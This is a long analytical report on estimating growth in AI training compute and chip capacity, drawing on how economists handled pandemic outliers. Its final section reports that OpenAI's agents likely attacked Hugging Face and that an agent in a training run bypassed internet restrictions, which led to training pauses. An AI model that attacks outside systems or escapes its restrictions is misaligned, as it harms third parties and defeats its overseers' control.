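Excluding the two models is therefore reasonable when estimating how fast developers raise their budgets for general-purpose models. It is harder to defend when forecasting the largest training run of a given year, because AlphaGo shows that one developer can suddenly move ten times ahead of everyone else. One solution is to exclude the two models when estimating the slope but include them when estimating the size of forecast errors. Excluding them lowers the mean squared error of the simple curve from 0.74 to 0.53,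 so a forecast interval based only on the remaining models would be too narrow.

Comparisons of training compute are also inconsistent if they count all of AlphaGo Zero's reinforcement learning but none of a language model's. Epoch AI records fine-tuning compute in a separate column of its database, according to *Estimation*, its guide to how it calculates the database's figures. A March 2026 copy of the database on DataHub also has a separate column for post-training compute, a category that includes reinforcement learning from human feedback.

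Such an omission can make growth appear to slow. Suppose total compute grows 5x a year while the share used for reinforcement learning rises from zero to half over two years. An analyst who leaves out reinforcement learning would then estimate growth of about 3.5x a year.

In a later analysis, Epoch AI started the window in 2018, which leaves out both AlphaGo models without a special rule. It found growth of 4.17x a year for the running top ten, with 80% of bootstrap estimates between 3.74x and 4.62x. Results were similar for the top 5 and top 15, and for windows starting in 2017 or 2019.

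The same analysis broke the growth into yearly increases of 1.7x in the number of chips in a training run, 1.5x in the length of the run and 1.4x in the speed of the hardware. Developers cannot keep extending training runs at that pace for long, since a run that lasts for years would produce an outdated model. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, compute would grow only 2.4x to 2.7x a year.

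### Language models catch up with the frontier

Epoch AI analysed language models from June 2017, when Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the design used in nearly all later language models. It had only 21 compute estimates for notable language models from before that date. Between June 2017 and May 2024, the training compute of notable language models grew 9.5x a year, more than twice as fast as that of notable models in general.

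For the running top ten language models, a simple exponential fit gives growth of 10.0x a year, with a BIC of 151.2. A kinked fit has a better (lower) BIC of 136.3 and gives growth of 5.0x a year (interval 3.1x to 7.3x) after a break in June 2020, the month after GPT-3 came out.

According to Epoch AI, early language models were small compared with the largest AI systems, so developers could increase their training compute faster than the frontier was growing. If a group of models' training compute grows 10x a year and the frontier grows 5x, the gap between them halves every year. Once the group has caught up, it can only grow as fast as the frontier. The break in 2020 therefore does not necessarily mean that anyone became less willing to spend money on language models.

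A forecaster who missed this change and extended growth of 10x a year from GPT-3 would have predicted about 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP for March 2023, nine times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The change was also hard to date. Even with almost four years of later data, Epoch AI's interval for the break ran from April 2019 to December 2021.

The later growth rate is uncertain too. A discontinuous curve scores 135.7, slightly better than the kinked one, and gives growth of 6.7x a year. Epoch AI accepted that growth of up to 7x a year was consistent with the evidence but preferred 5x, which is closer to its estimate for all frontier models. The two estimates agree partly because the largest language models after 2020 were mostly also the largest models overall.

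Estimates for single companies are even less precise. Training compute grew 5.3x a year for OpenAI's top models, with an interval of 2.5x to 10.2x, compared with 4.9x for Google DeepMind's and 7.1x for Meta's. For OpenAI's main GPT series alone, Epoch AI estimated 10.9x a year from five models, with an interval of 4.0x to 62.6x.

### Checking the trend against GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra

Projecting from GPT-3 at 4x to 5x a year comes close to GPT-4's training compute. It also matches that of Gemini Ultra, which Google DeepMind announced in December 2023 and which was the largest model with a compute estimate in May 2024. But Epoch AI derived the range from data that included both models, so although the range describes growth in this period, the match doesn't show that it could have predicted that growth.

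A fairer test uses only models released before GPT-3. From 2010 to June 2020, compute grew 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models. Projections from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP at each rate, in units of 10²⁵ FLOP, are:

| Growth per year | Source of the rate | March 2023 (GPT-4: 2) | December 2023 (Gemini Ultra: 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2x | Notable models before GPT-3 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
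| 4x | Lower end of the 2024 range | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| 5x | Upper end of the 2024 range | 2.7 | 8.4 |
| 6.9x | Frontier models before GPT-3 | 6.6 | 26 |

Epoch AI judged the older growth rates reasonably consistent with GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, and the training compute of both models does fall between the two projections. However, those projections differ by a factor of more than eight for March 2023 and almost 15 for December. A forecaster in 2020 would have had to choose between them, and the obvious choice for predicting the largest models was the frontier rate. Its projection was too high by a factor of three for GPT-4 and five for Gemini Ultra. Even the bottom of its 90% interval, 5.9x a year, gives twice GPT-4's compute.

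The notable-model rate was too low by a factor of almost three in both cases. Training compute grew about 4.5x a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4, close to the geometric mean of the two older rates, but nobody in 2020 had a good reason to average them.

The test also depends on Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, which is in a "speculative" category where the true value may be about 31 times higher or lower. Errors up to that size would put growth since GPT-3 anywhere from 1.3x to 15x a year. Lohn's calculation suggests that the actual error is much smaller. He used cloud prices and OpenAI's claim that it had spent $100 million on GPT-4 to estimate that training took between 1.4 × 10²⁵ and 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

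Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had the largest known training run in Epoch AI's July 2026 summary, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That implies growth of 4.3x a year since GPT-3, within the range Epoch AI recommended in 2024. Projections from GPT-3 would have been about four times too low for Grok 4 at the old notable-model rate, and about twelve times too high at the old frontier rate.

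## How economists treated the pandemic months in their models

Economists have closely studied whether to exclude extreme data from their models, as Epoch AI did when it left the two AlphaGo models out of its trend. In spring 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic produced monthly figures far outside the range of the data economists had used to build their forecasting models. US unemployment rose by 10 percentage points in April, to 14.7%, about a hundred times its typical monthly change. Payroll employment fell by about 15% in the same month, nearly 16 times the largest previous monthly fall. Personal income rose by about 12%, mainly because of emergency government payments.

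Every later data sample will include the pandemic months, so forecasters had to decide how to handle them. Economists proposed several methods within two years and tested them on the recovery that followed.

### Why a few months can distort the estimates

The standard tool is the vector autoregression (VAR), which forecasts several variables together from their recent values. If y_t is the list of variables in month t, the model is

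y_t = C + B₁·y_(t−1) + … + B_p·y_(t−p) + ε_t

Here C is a set of constants, each B is a table of coefficients, p is the number of past months used and ε_t is the forecast error, or shock. Each variable depends on the past values of all the others, so past unemployment can help forecast consumption. To forecast more than one month ahead, the forecaster feeds each month's forecast back into the equation.

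Such models have many coefficients. *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility* (Carriero, Clark and colleagues, 2022) uses the past 12 months of 16 variables, so each equation has 193 coefficients to estimate from 745 months of data. Economists therefore usually begin with a prior, an assumption that pulls the coefficients towards simple values such as those of a random walk.

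Ordinary estimation minimises the sum of squared errors, so an error 70 times the usual size counts as much as 4,900 ordinary ones. Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, estimated that the shocks of April 2020 were about that large. In their sample of 378 months, with the old coefficients, April 2020 alone would add about 13 times as much to the sum as all the ordinary months together. Minimising the sum therefore moves the coefficients towards values that fit April 2020 better and the other months worse.

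When Lenza and Primiceri treated March to May 2020 as ordinary data, the estimated effects of a rise in unemployment grew over time instead of fading. Carriero and colleagues found similar distortions. With data up to April, their model with constant shock variance gave a median forecast of −136% for payroll growth in May at an annual rate, equivalent to losing about another 11% of all jobs in one month.

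### Leaving the months out

The simplest treatment is to exclude the extreme months from the estimation. In *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, Schorfheide and Song (2021) estimated an eleven-variable model they had developed before the pandemic, using only data up to January 2020. They published new forecasts every month from April 2020 to August 2021, so they could not adjust the model with hindsight.

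The first forecasts were poor. In April, the model's median forecast for the second quarter was a 2.8% fall in GDP and 5.2% unemployment, but GDP fell by 9.4% and unemployment averaged 13.1%. The May forecast was too pessimistic. It predicted that GDP would stay 15% to 20% below its December 2019 level until the end of 2021, but GDP had returned to its pre-pandemic level by the middle of that year.

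A month excluded from the estimation still affects the forecast, because the forecast starts from the latest data. Carriero and colleagues illustrate this with a one-variable model whose forecast for h months ahead is π^h·y_t, where y_t is the latest value. An extreme y_t enters this forecast directly, even if the analyst ignored it when estimating π. If π is 0.95, a 10% fall this month still implies a 5.4% shortfall a year later. Schorfheide and Song's model was estimated on decades of data in which shocks faded slowly, so it projected April's collapse far into the future.

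From July 2020 onwards, the model's forecasts were about as accurate as the median of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. Both missed the rise in inflation in 2021. The comparison covers only 17 monthly forecasts and six surveys, all from one recession and recovery, and Schorfheide and Song judged accuracy from charts instead of calculating average errors. They recommend dropping the data from March to June 2020 and keeping all later data.

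They also say that excluding the pandemic months makes sense only if the shock was unusually large but did not change how the economy works. If it had, forecasters should have kept the new data and perhaps discounted the old.

### Scaling up the variance

Lenza and Primiceri kept the extreme months but allowed their shocks to be larger. They replaced ε_t in the equation with s_t·ε_t, where the scale factor s_t equals 1 before March 2020. They estimated a separate factor for each of March, April and May. After May, the part of the factor above 1 shrinks each month to a fraction ρ of its previous value.

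Dividing the equation by s_t turns it back into an ordinary VAR, with each month weighted by 1/s_t². The estimated scale factors were about 17 for March, 70 for April and 20 for May. April therefore counts 1/4,900 as much as an ordinary month, and the three months together count less than one hundredth as much. Excluding a month is the same as giving it an infinite scale factor, so, as expected, both methods produced almost the same coefficients. *Pandemic Priors*, which uses a separate adjustable term for each pandemic month, also treats exclusion as a limiting case. The best setting in its empirical test suppressed most, but not all, of the signal from those months.

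The two methods differ much more in their forecast intervals. A model estimated without the pandemic months assumes that future shocks will be as small as those before 2020. Lenza and Primiceri originally warned that this "vastly underestimates uncertainty", because large shocks were likely to continue for some time. In the published version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022), they wrote only that it may underestimate uncertainty.

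How much wider the intervals should be depends on ρ. The first version had no data on ρ because its sample ended in May 2020, so it assumed a value around 0.8. If shocks start at 20 times their normal size, after a year they would be 2.3 times normal with ρ at 0.8 and 11 times normal with ρ at 0.95. This modest change in ρ therefore makes the one-month-ahead interval almost five times as wide.

When Schorfheide and Song later applied the method to their own model, the estimated factor declined too slowly and the intervals for GDP in 2021 were unreasonably wide. *Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap* (2025) reports an even slower decline for the euro area, with ρ at about 0.98.

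The warning was still partly right, because intervals based only on calm data were too narrow in some cases. Unemployment fell faster than Schorfheide and Song's July 2020 forecast and ended up outside its 90% interval. Consumption in the second quarter of 2021 was also outside the 90% interval of their December forecast. However, scaling the variance made the intervals for GDP too wide.

### Treating outliers as recurring events

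Both methods require the analyst to know which months are abnormal. Carriero and colleagues wanted a model that could identify outliers itself, including those before the pandemic. They started from stochastic volatility, a common method in which the variance of the shocks changes gradually. Its weakness is that the logarithm of the variance follows a random walk, so after a sudden jump the model projects the higher variance indefinitely.

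They therefore added two temporary components. The first leaves the size of a variable's shock unchanged in most months, but has a small probability of multiplying it by a number between 2 and 20. The second allows for smaller, more frequent outliers. Neither carries over into the next month, so the model can treat an extreme value as a brief event without predicting that more will follow.

In April 2020, the standard version's volatility estimate for payroll growth rose from below 10 to almost 60, and was still around 20 in September. The extended version's estimate peaked higher, at about 90, but most of this was attributed to an outlier, and the lasting part never rose above about 12. The median forecasts for May were similar, at −17.8% and −20.1% a year, but the extended version's intervals were much narrower.

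Carriero and colleagues compared this with a stricter form of exclusion. They treated any value more than five interquartile ranges from a variable's median as missing, both when estimating the model and at the starting point of the forecast. (The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the data.) This produced sensible central forecasts but often very narrow forecast intervals.

The tight intervals led to a poor result when the models were scored by the probability each had given to what happened next. From March 2020 to February 2021, the missing-data version scored about 950 log points worse than standard stochastic volatility. Overconfidence lowers this kind of score sharply. Under a normal distribution, a single error of 40 standard deviations lowers it by 800 log points, so a few months can decide the result.

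Modelling outliers did not make forecasts worse in other periods. In a test covering 1975 to 2017, the extended model's central forecasts were as accurate as the standard model's. Its full forecast distributions were 2% to 6% more accurate one year ahead and up to 15% more accurate two years ahead. However, standard stochastic volatility fitted best in the calm years from 1985 to 2007, when the extra components had little to explain.

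### How much old data to keep after a break

All of these treatments give full weight to data from before 2020. That is right if the pandemic did not change how the economy behaves, but if it caused a structural break, the forecaster must decide how much of the older data to use. Pesaran and Timmermann analyse this choice as a trade-off between bias and variance. Including older data biases the estimate towards a value that no longer applies, but reduces its variance by averaging out more of the random scatter.

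The simplest case is a forecast equal to the average of past observations. Suppose the forecaster uses v₁ observations from before the break and v₂ from after it, with the same scatter variance σ² throughout. If the break changed the true average by δ standard deviations, the expected squared forecast error is

σ²·(1 + δ²·w² + 1/(v₁ + v₂)), where w = v₁/(v₁ + v₂)

The 1 is the unavoidable effect of the next shock. The second term is the squared bias from old data and the third is the sampling error. With four observations since the break, the last two terms add up to:

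| Size of break (δ) | No old observations | 1 old | 4 old | 12 old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 1.13 | 2.31 |

Using four observations from before the break reduces the avoidable error by a quarter when the break is smallest, but using even one makes the forecast worse when the break is largest. If yearly growth in training compute varied by 0.3 orders of magnitude, the smallest break would be a fall from 5x to about 3.5x a year, and the largest would be a fall from 5x to 1.3x.

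In this example, the best share of old data is 1/(2·δ²·v₂), or all of it if the formula gives more than 1. The share falls as new data accumulate. For the smallest break, it is one half with four new observations and one quarter with eight.

Pesaran and Timmermann also show that old data become more valuable if the variance rises at the break, because each new observation is then less reliable. If only the variance changes, the best estimate of the average uses all the data, while the forecast interval should use the new variance. Lenza and Primiceri treat the pandemic in the same way, keeping their model's coefficients unchanged but allowing much larger shocks.

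The formula is hard to apply in practice because it needs the date and size of the break. When Pesaran and Timmermann estimated both from simulated data, choosing the window by this trade-off usually did slightly worse than using only the data after the estimated break. Small breaks were especially hard to date. In samples of 100 observations with a small break after the 25th, the average estimated date was the 16th. Averaging forecasts from many different windows worked better for small breaks because it does not require a break date.

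### Separating the trend from the size of surprises

Data from April 2020 are little help in estimating how unemployment normally affects consumption, but they show that unemployment can rise by ten points in a month. Forecasters can leave such an extreme month out when they estimate the trend and still include it when they estimate how large forecast errors can be, as with the AlphaGo models.

Suppose 377 months have shocks with a standard deviation of 1 and one month has a shock of 70. If the analyst includes that month and assumes constant variance, the estimated standard deviation is 3.7, so the intervals are almost four times too wide for ordinary months. If the analyst leaves it out, the intervals suit ordinary months, but the model gives an event like April 2020 practically no chance. Treating the shock as a rare event that occurs once in 378 months gives about a 3% chance of another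 in any one year. Compared with leaving the month out, this hardly changes the 90% interval for a single month, but it does change an estimate of the worst case.

However, one event gives little information about how often such events occur. If they occur at random at a constant rate, a 95% interval for the average time between them runs from about 6 years to more than 1,200. A longer history with several outliers narrows this range, which is one advantage of Carriero and colleagues' approach.

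The pandemic remedies worked because of three favourable conditions. First, economists had long monthly series. Schorfheide and Song's data began in 1964, so they lost almost no information by dropping four months. An analyst with ten yearly observations loses a tenth of the data by dropping one.

Second, the shock had an external cause and a known date, so forecasters could single out March 2020 without searching for points that fitted badly. Ng (2021), in *Modeling Macroeconomic Variations After COVID-19*, therefore added the pandemic to a VAR as a separate outside shock. With that shock accounted for, the economy's responses to other shocks looked similar before and after the pandemic began. Some of the AI shocks since 2023 came from developers' own decisions, which makes it harder to separate cause from response.

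Third, the economy largely returned to its earlier pattern, so coefficients from before 2020 remained useful. Carriero and colleagues found that most coefficients in their models with changing volatility hardly changed between January 2020 and early 2021, though they considered the period too short for a formal test. Nobody could have confirmed this in April 2020, when forecasters had to choose a treatment. When Schorfheide and Song excluded the crisis months, they were assuming that the economy had not changed, and the forecasts did not support that assumption until the second half of the year.

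## The chip surge of 2023, GPT-5's smaller training run and the 2026 training pauses

AI chip sales surged in 2023, OpenAI trained GPT-5 in 2025 with less compute than its predecessor, and OpenAI and Anthropic paused part of their training in 2026. Researchers who track AI compute have had to choose whether to keep such data, drop them or give them less weight, as economists had to in 2020. The choice makes a large difference for GPT-5, a moderate one for chips and almost none for the pauses.

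### A surge in spending on chips

Epoch AI measures the computing power of AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could perform as many 8-bit operations per second. In November 2026, it estimated that the computing power sold each quarter had grown 2.5x a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The growth rate in 2023 was about 6x a year.

Epoch AI links the surge to the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, after which companies rushed to expand their capacity for training and running AI models. Nvidia's H100, which had just gone on sale, met most of the demand. In Epoch AI's data, quarterly sales rose from about 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 to 534,000 a year later, and the combined share of the H100 and the closely related H200 rose from 36% to 79%.

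Buyers got this extra computing power by spending more, since performance per dollar hardly changed. Prices and sales compiled by Epoch AI show that quarterly spending rose fourfold within 2023, from $3.8 billion to $15.5 billion in 2025 dollars.

A simplified series shows how much the surge affects a fitted trend. Suppose sales grew exactly 6x from the last quarter of 2022 to the last quarter of 2023, then 2.5x a year until the third quarter of 2026. A straight line through the logarithms gives:

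| Treatment of 2023 | Growth per year | Growth over the next three years |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it, equal weight | 3.0x | 26-fold |
| Halve the weight with each year of age | 2.7x | 20-fold |
| Drop it | 2.5x | 16-fold |

Leaving out 2023 gives the best central forecast here, because sales stayed at their higher level after the surge but did not keep growing as fast. For the surge to repeat, buyers would have to quadruple their spending on AI chips again, from a much higher base of about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. As with the AlphaGo models, any estimate of forecast error should still include the surge.

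Starting in 2024 leaves only about eleven quarters of data. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further within that period, but they are not statistically significant. They may also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia still recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

New chip generations can quickly raise the total computing power shipped. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the TPUs (Google's AI chips) that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number of chips rose by only about 65%, and a shift to more powerful chips accounted for the rest.

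### Stocks, sales and missing manufacturers

Epoch AI has published several other growth rates for computing capacity. They differ because they cover different chips, periods and quantities:

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Installed Nvidia chips | Since 2019 | 2.3x |
| Quarterly sales | Since 2022 | 3.3x |
| Quarterly sales | Since 2024 | 2.5x |
| Installed chips worldwide | 2025 | About 3x |
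| Largest single data centre | Since August 2024 | 3.3x |
| Capacity for running AI agents | One year, published November 2026 | 4.6x |

Epoch AI presents its 3.3x figure as growth in total available capacity but calculated it from quarterly sales. The fit starts in 2022, so it includes the 2023 surge, and its 90% interval runs from 2.7x to 4.1x.

A change in coverage may also have raised the growth estimate. The data cover only Nvidia and Google before 2024, and add AMD, Amazon and Huawei from then on. Epoch AI describes the effect as minimal because the added manufacturers made up less than 10% of production in early 2024, but they account for about 25% of the computing power sold that quarter in its own table. If their share had been 25% in earlier years too, complete data would have shown growth of about 3x instead of 3.3x. Their earlier share was probably smaller, so the size of the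 correction is uncertain. A window that starts in 2024 avoids both this problem and the surge.

The installed stock of chips responds to a surge more slowly than sales do because it includes chips from earlier years. Epoch AI's table of Nvidia chips implies that the stock grew only 1.7x between the last quarters of 2022 and 2023, while sales grew almost sixfold. The stock then grew 2.7x the following year. An analyst looking only at the stock would have dated the surge to 2024.

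If sales keep growing at a constant rate, the stock eventually grows at the same rate. Until then, neither growth rate can be substituted for the other. Sales show changes in demand sooner, but the stock is closer to what developers can use.

Growth estimates also depend on how performance is measured. In November 2026, Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6x in a year, while ordinary computing capacity had grown 2.6x. The higher figure comes from an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips, which often limit how fast a trained model can run.

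### Performance per dollar rises in steps

Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar rose 49% a year from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. For each quarter, it added up the peak performance of all chips sold and divided the total by what buyers spent on them, so widely sold chips count for more than rare ones.

Growth was 6% a year until mid-2024. It then rose to roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which made up almost four-fifths of spending by the end of 2025. Neither rate is a good basis for a forecast, because each covers only part of a product cycle.

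Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did at its launch in 2016. This longer comparison supports the average, since it also works out at 49% a year over nine years.

These rates explain much of the growth in chip sales. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts growth in Nvidia's AI sales since the surge at about 70% a year. Multiplying this 1.7x growth in spending by 1.49x growth in performance per dollar gives 2.5x a year, which matches the estimated growth in computing power sold since 2024. Using the performance growth rate from the slow period would give 1.8x, and using the rate from the Blackwell period would give 3.4x.

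The 49% figure is still approximate because it uses peak specifications and one price for most chips. For Google and Amazon, which design chips mainly for their own use, Epoch AI uses the production cost plus the manufacturing partner's margin as the price. This makes their chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer, so a change in their share of spending can change the estimated rate even if no chip improves.

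### Why OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. It had previously increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-number generation of GPT. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 broke this pattern and very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5.

GPT-5's training run was smaller because of how OpenAI divided it between pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict large amounts of text. Post-training then improves its behaviour and skills, partly through reinforcement learning. Until recently, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training.

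Around September 2024, researchers found better ways to use post-training compute in reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these methods could cut pre-training compute about tenfold without lowering performance. In its example, a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train performs no better than one that uses the new methods and costs $20 million to pre-train and the same $2 million to post-train.

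Epoch AI infers that GPT-5's training run was smaller from what the new methods made possible and the limits OpenAI faced, without a direct measurement of the run. It says the exact compute figures are uncertain, and its estimate of a tenfold saving comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks. Its dollar figures are also illustrative, since it thinks GPT-4.5 cost slightly less than the roughly $500 million spent on Grok 4.

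OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI argues that this would have required more experiments, post-training data and time. OpenAI was under pressure to release something soon because Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023.

Chips were also scarce. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 graphics processors at the start of 2025. A 100-fold increase in compute per generation would have meant pre-training a model with about 10²⁷ FLOP, which would have required at least 200,000 of them. OpenAI would probably have had to commit around half of its chips for three months, when it also needed chips to run experiments and serve its users.

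Although GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, Epoch AI cites projections that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 probably used more compute than GPT-4.5 if experiments are counted as well as final runs.

### Treating GPT-5 as an outlier

GPT-5's effect on the trend depends on which models the analyst includes. Epoch AI's dashboard uses a top-five rule, which would exclude GPT-5 if five larger language models already existed.

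Training compute grew much more slowly for the best models than for the largest ones. Epoch AI notes that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. That is growth of at most 1.6x a year, compared with 5x a year for the largest models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly outperform competitors' best models.

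For a series of OpenAI's own main models, the analyst has to decide what to do with GPT-5. Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, and GPT-5 only a tenth as much as GPT-4.5. Fitting a line from GPT-3 onwards gives:

| Treatment of GPT-5 | Growth per year | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 2.7x | 21-fold |
| Give it half weight | 3.1x | 30-fold |
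| Drop it | 3.9x | 61-fold |

GPT-5 alone changes the three-year forecast by a factor of three, because it is the last of only four points in the series. Either OpenAI temporarily changed how it used its compute, or it found a lasting way to develop better models with smaller training runs. Giving GPT-5 half weight is a compromise between these explanations and does not determine which is correct.

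Epoch AI expected the change to be temporary. It cited an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pre-training compute, post-training would catch up in eight months. After that, any further large increase in post-training compute would also substantially raise the total. In September 2025, Epoch AI therefore thought post-training compute could not keep growing this fast for much more than a year, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

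OpenAI was also adding chips quickly, which would ease the shortage. Epoch AI acknowledged that a lack of good training data or reinforcement learning tasks might delay the recovery. It also said that training compute was becoming harder to define. For example, if a large model generates the training data for a smaller one, an analyst must decide whether to include the larger model's training compute in the smaller model's total.

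The evidence since then has not settled the question. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but testing the prediction requires a reliable estimate of its training compute. The largest known run in Epoch AI's July 2026 summary was still Grok 4, from a year earlier. In the Transformer article, You did not expect a new pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. If total training compute first reached that level in January 2027, the record would have doubled in the 18 months since Grok 4, which is growth of only 1.6x a year.

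### What the 5x trend still rests on

In November 2026, Epoch AI still reported growth of 5x a year since 2020 for the largest language models. In May 2026, it said it had limited data on closed frontier models beyond early 2025. Most of the leading systems are closed, meaning their developers do not release them for download, so little of the evidence for the 5x rate can come from the latest models.

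The dashboard also gives total growth since 2020 as about 10,000-fold. At 5x a year, that growth takes 5.7 years. Growth at the same rate from January 2020 to November 2026 would have reached about 60,000-fold. The 10,000-fold figure is rounded, but it fits a record that effectively ends in 2025 better than one that includes 2026.

As with the 2024 re-estimate, the long window would hide a recent slowdown even if the data were complete. If growth had fallen to 2x a year in early 2025 and models had kept coming out at a steady rate, the fitted growth rate would still be 4.3x a year in November 2026, within the dashboard's 90% interval. The unchanged estimate is therefore good evidence about average growth since 2020 but weak evidence about growth since early 2025.

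Data on computing capacity provide an indirect check. From OpenAI's published power capacity, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's computing power rose from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. That is roughly 4x a year. Epoch AI also found that the capacity of the largest single data centre had grown 3.3x a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. If training runs also became 1.4x longer each year, that growth would support a 4.6x annual increase in compute per run.

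The performance of earlier leading AI supercomputers grew more slowly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that it doubled every nine months, or grew about 2.5x a year. Developers had to train for longer or across several sites to raise training compute faster than that.

Capacity figures show that growth near 5x was physically possible, but not that it happened, because developers also use their chips to run experiments and serve customers. For example, OpenAI probably used a smaller final training run for GPT-5 even as its total computing power grew fourfold.

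### Growth rates from yearly medians

Comparing yearly averages is one way to emphasise recent data, but it can produce misleading growth rates when the sample changes. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) used Epoch AI's notable models to estimate growth in training requirements. The median model's compute rose 48x in 2024 and 1.35x in 2025. They attributed the 2024 increase to the arrival and rapid development of large language models, set it aside and used 1.35x as their growth rate.

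Their table gives two other statistics for the same models, and these show the opposite pattern:

| Training compute of notable models | Growth in 2024 | Growth in 2025 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 48x | 1.35x | 8.0x |
| Mean | 3.0x | 6.5x | 4.4x |
| Maximum | 0.76x | 13x | 3.2x |

Growth appears to have nearly stopped in 2025 when measured by the median, but to have accelerated when measured by the mean or the maximum. Over five years, growth of 1.35x a year compounds to about 4.5x, while the mean's 4.4x a year compounds to more than 1,600x.

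Much of the 48x jump probably comes from a change in the mix of models. The sample shrank from 65 models in 2023 to 48 in 2024 and 37 in 2025. The smallest model of 2024 used about 12,000 times as much compute as the smallest of 2023. When small models drop out of a sample, the median rises even if no developer uses more compute.

Missing estimates can push the median in either direction. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the database had compute figures for only 44 of the 70 notable base models of 2023. Some models also enter the database late because developers publish them long after training. If the largest models lack estimates, recent growth will look too slow.

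The problem remains even without the 48x figure. The median for 2024 is the end point of the first growth rate and the starting point of the second, so if it is too high, growth looks too fast in 2024 and too slow in 2025. The averages over both years avoid this error because the 2024 value cancels out, but they still depend on which models are in the 2023 and 2025 samples.

The 1.35x rate is also imprecise. The range between the smallest and largest models suggests that compute varies across models in a single year with a standard deviation of about 1.1 orders of magnitude. With samples of 48 and 37 models, a 90% interval for growth in the median would run from about 0.4x to 4.2x, even if the mix of models had not changed. That interval includes both a large fall in compute and the 4.1x long-term rate for notable models.

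### Limits on longer runs and larger shares

Epoch AI estimates that training time has grown 1.4x a year since 2020, based on 38 language models that were among the five largest at release. It expects training runs to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029.

The limit comes from the cost of starting too early. For a fixed release date, a run that starts T years earlier has more time to train but uses older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, the useful output is proportional to

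T·e^(−g·T)

This is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that chips improve 1.35x a year and algorithms 3x, so g is ln(1.35) + ln(3), or about 1.40. The best length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. If algorithms improved only 2x a year, the best length would be about a year.

If training runs stopped getting longer, growth would fall from 5x a year to about 3.6x. Developers could make up for this by using more chips at once, either in larger data centres or across several sites. Forecasters can include this slowdown before it appears in the data, which they could not do for the surge or GPT-5. A forecast based only on a long estimation window would miss it, because it would extend the old growth rate past the limit on run length.

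The largest developers may also become unable to keep increasing their share of the world's chips. At 5x a year, training compute grows twice as fast as sales of new computing power. Even if runs become 1.4x longer each year, the share of new capacity used by the largest runs would have to rise by about 1.4x a year.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start with 20% and grow 4x a year while the world total grows 3x, their share reaches about 80% within five years. If the world total grows only 2.5x a year, as the newer estimate for chip sales suggests, they reach 80% in about three years. Their growth would then have to slow unless chip production accelerated.

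### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI's first training pause of 2026 followed a July attack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI found that its own agents had likely carried out the attack. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning for the deployment of its latest models. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

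Anthropic's pause was narrower. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, the company said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks.

OpenAI announced another pause by 25 September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had bypassed internet restrictions five days earlier. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools, which it defined broadly. It set no end date and said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

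A pause of two weeks has little effect on the compute trend. If it delays every later training run by 14 days, compute at a given date falls to

5^(−14/365) = 0.94

of its previous path, a reduction of about 6%. Researchers often cannot estimate the compute of a single model to within a factor of two. A delay of one month would lower compute by 13%, and three months by 33%. It would take more than five months to halve it, and more than eight to reduce it to a third.

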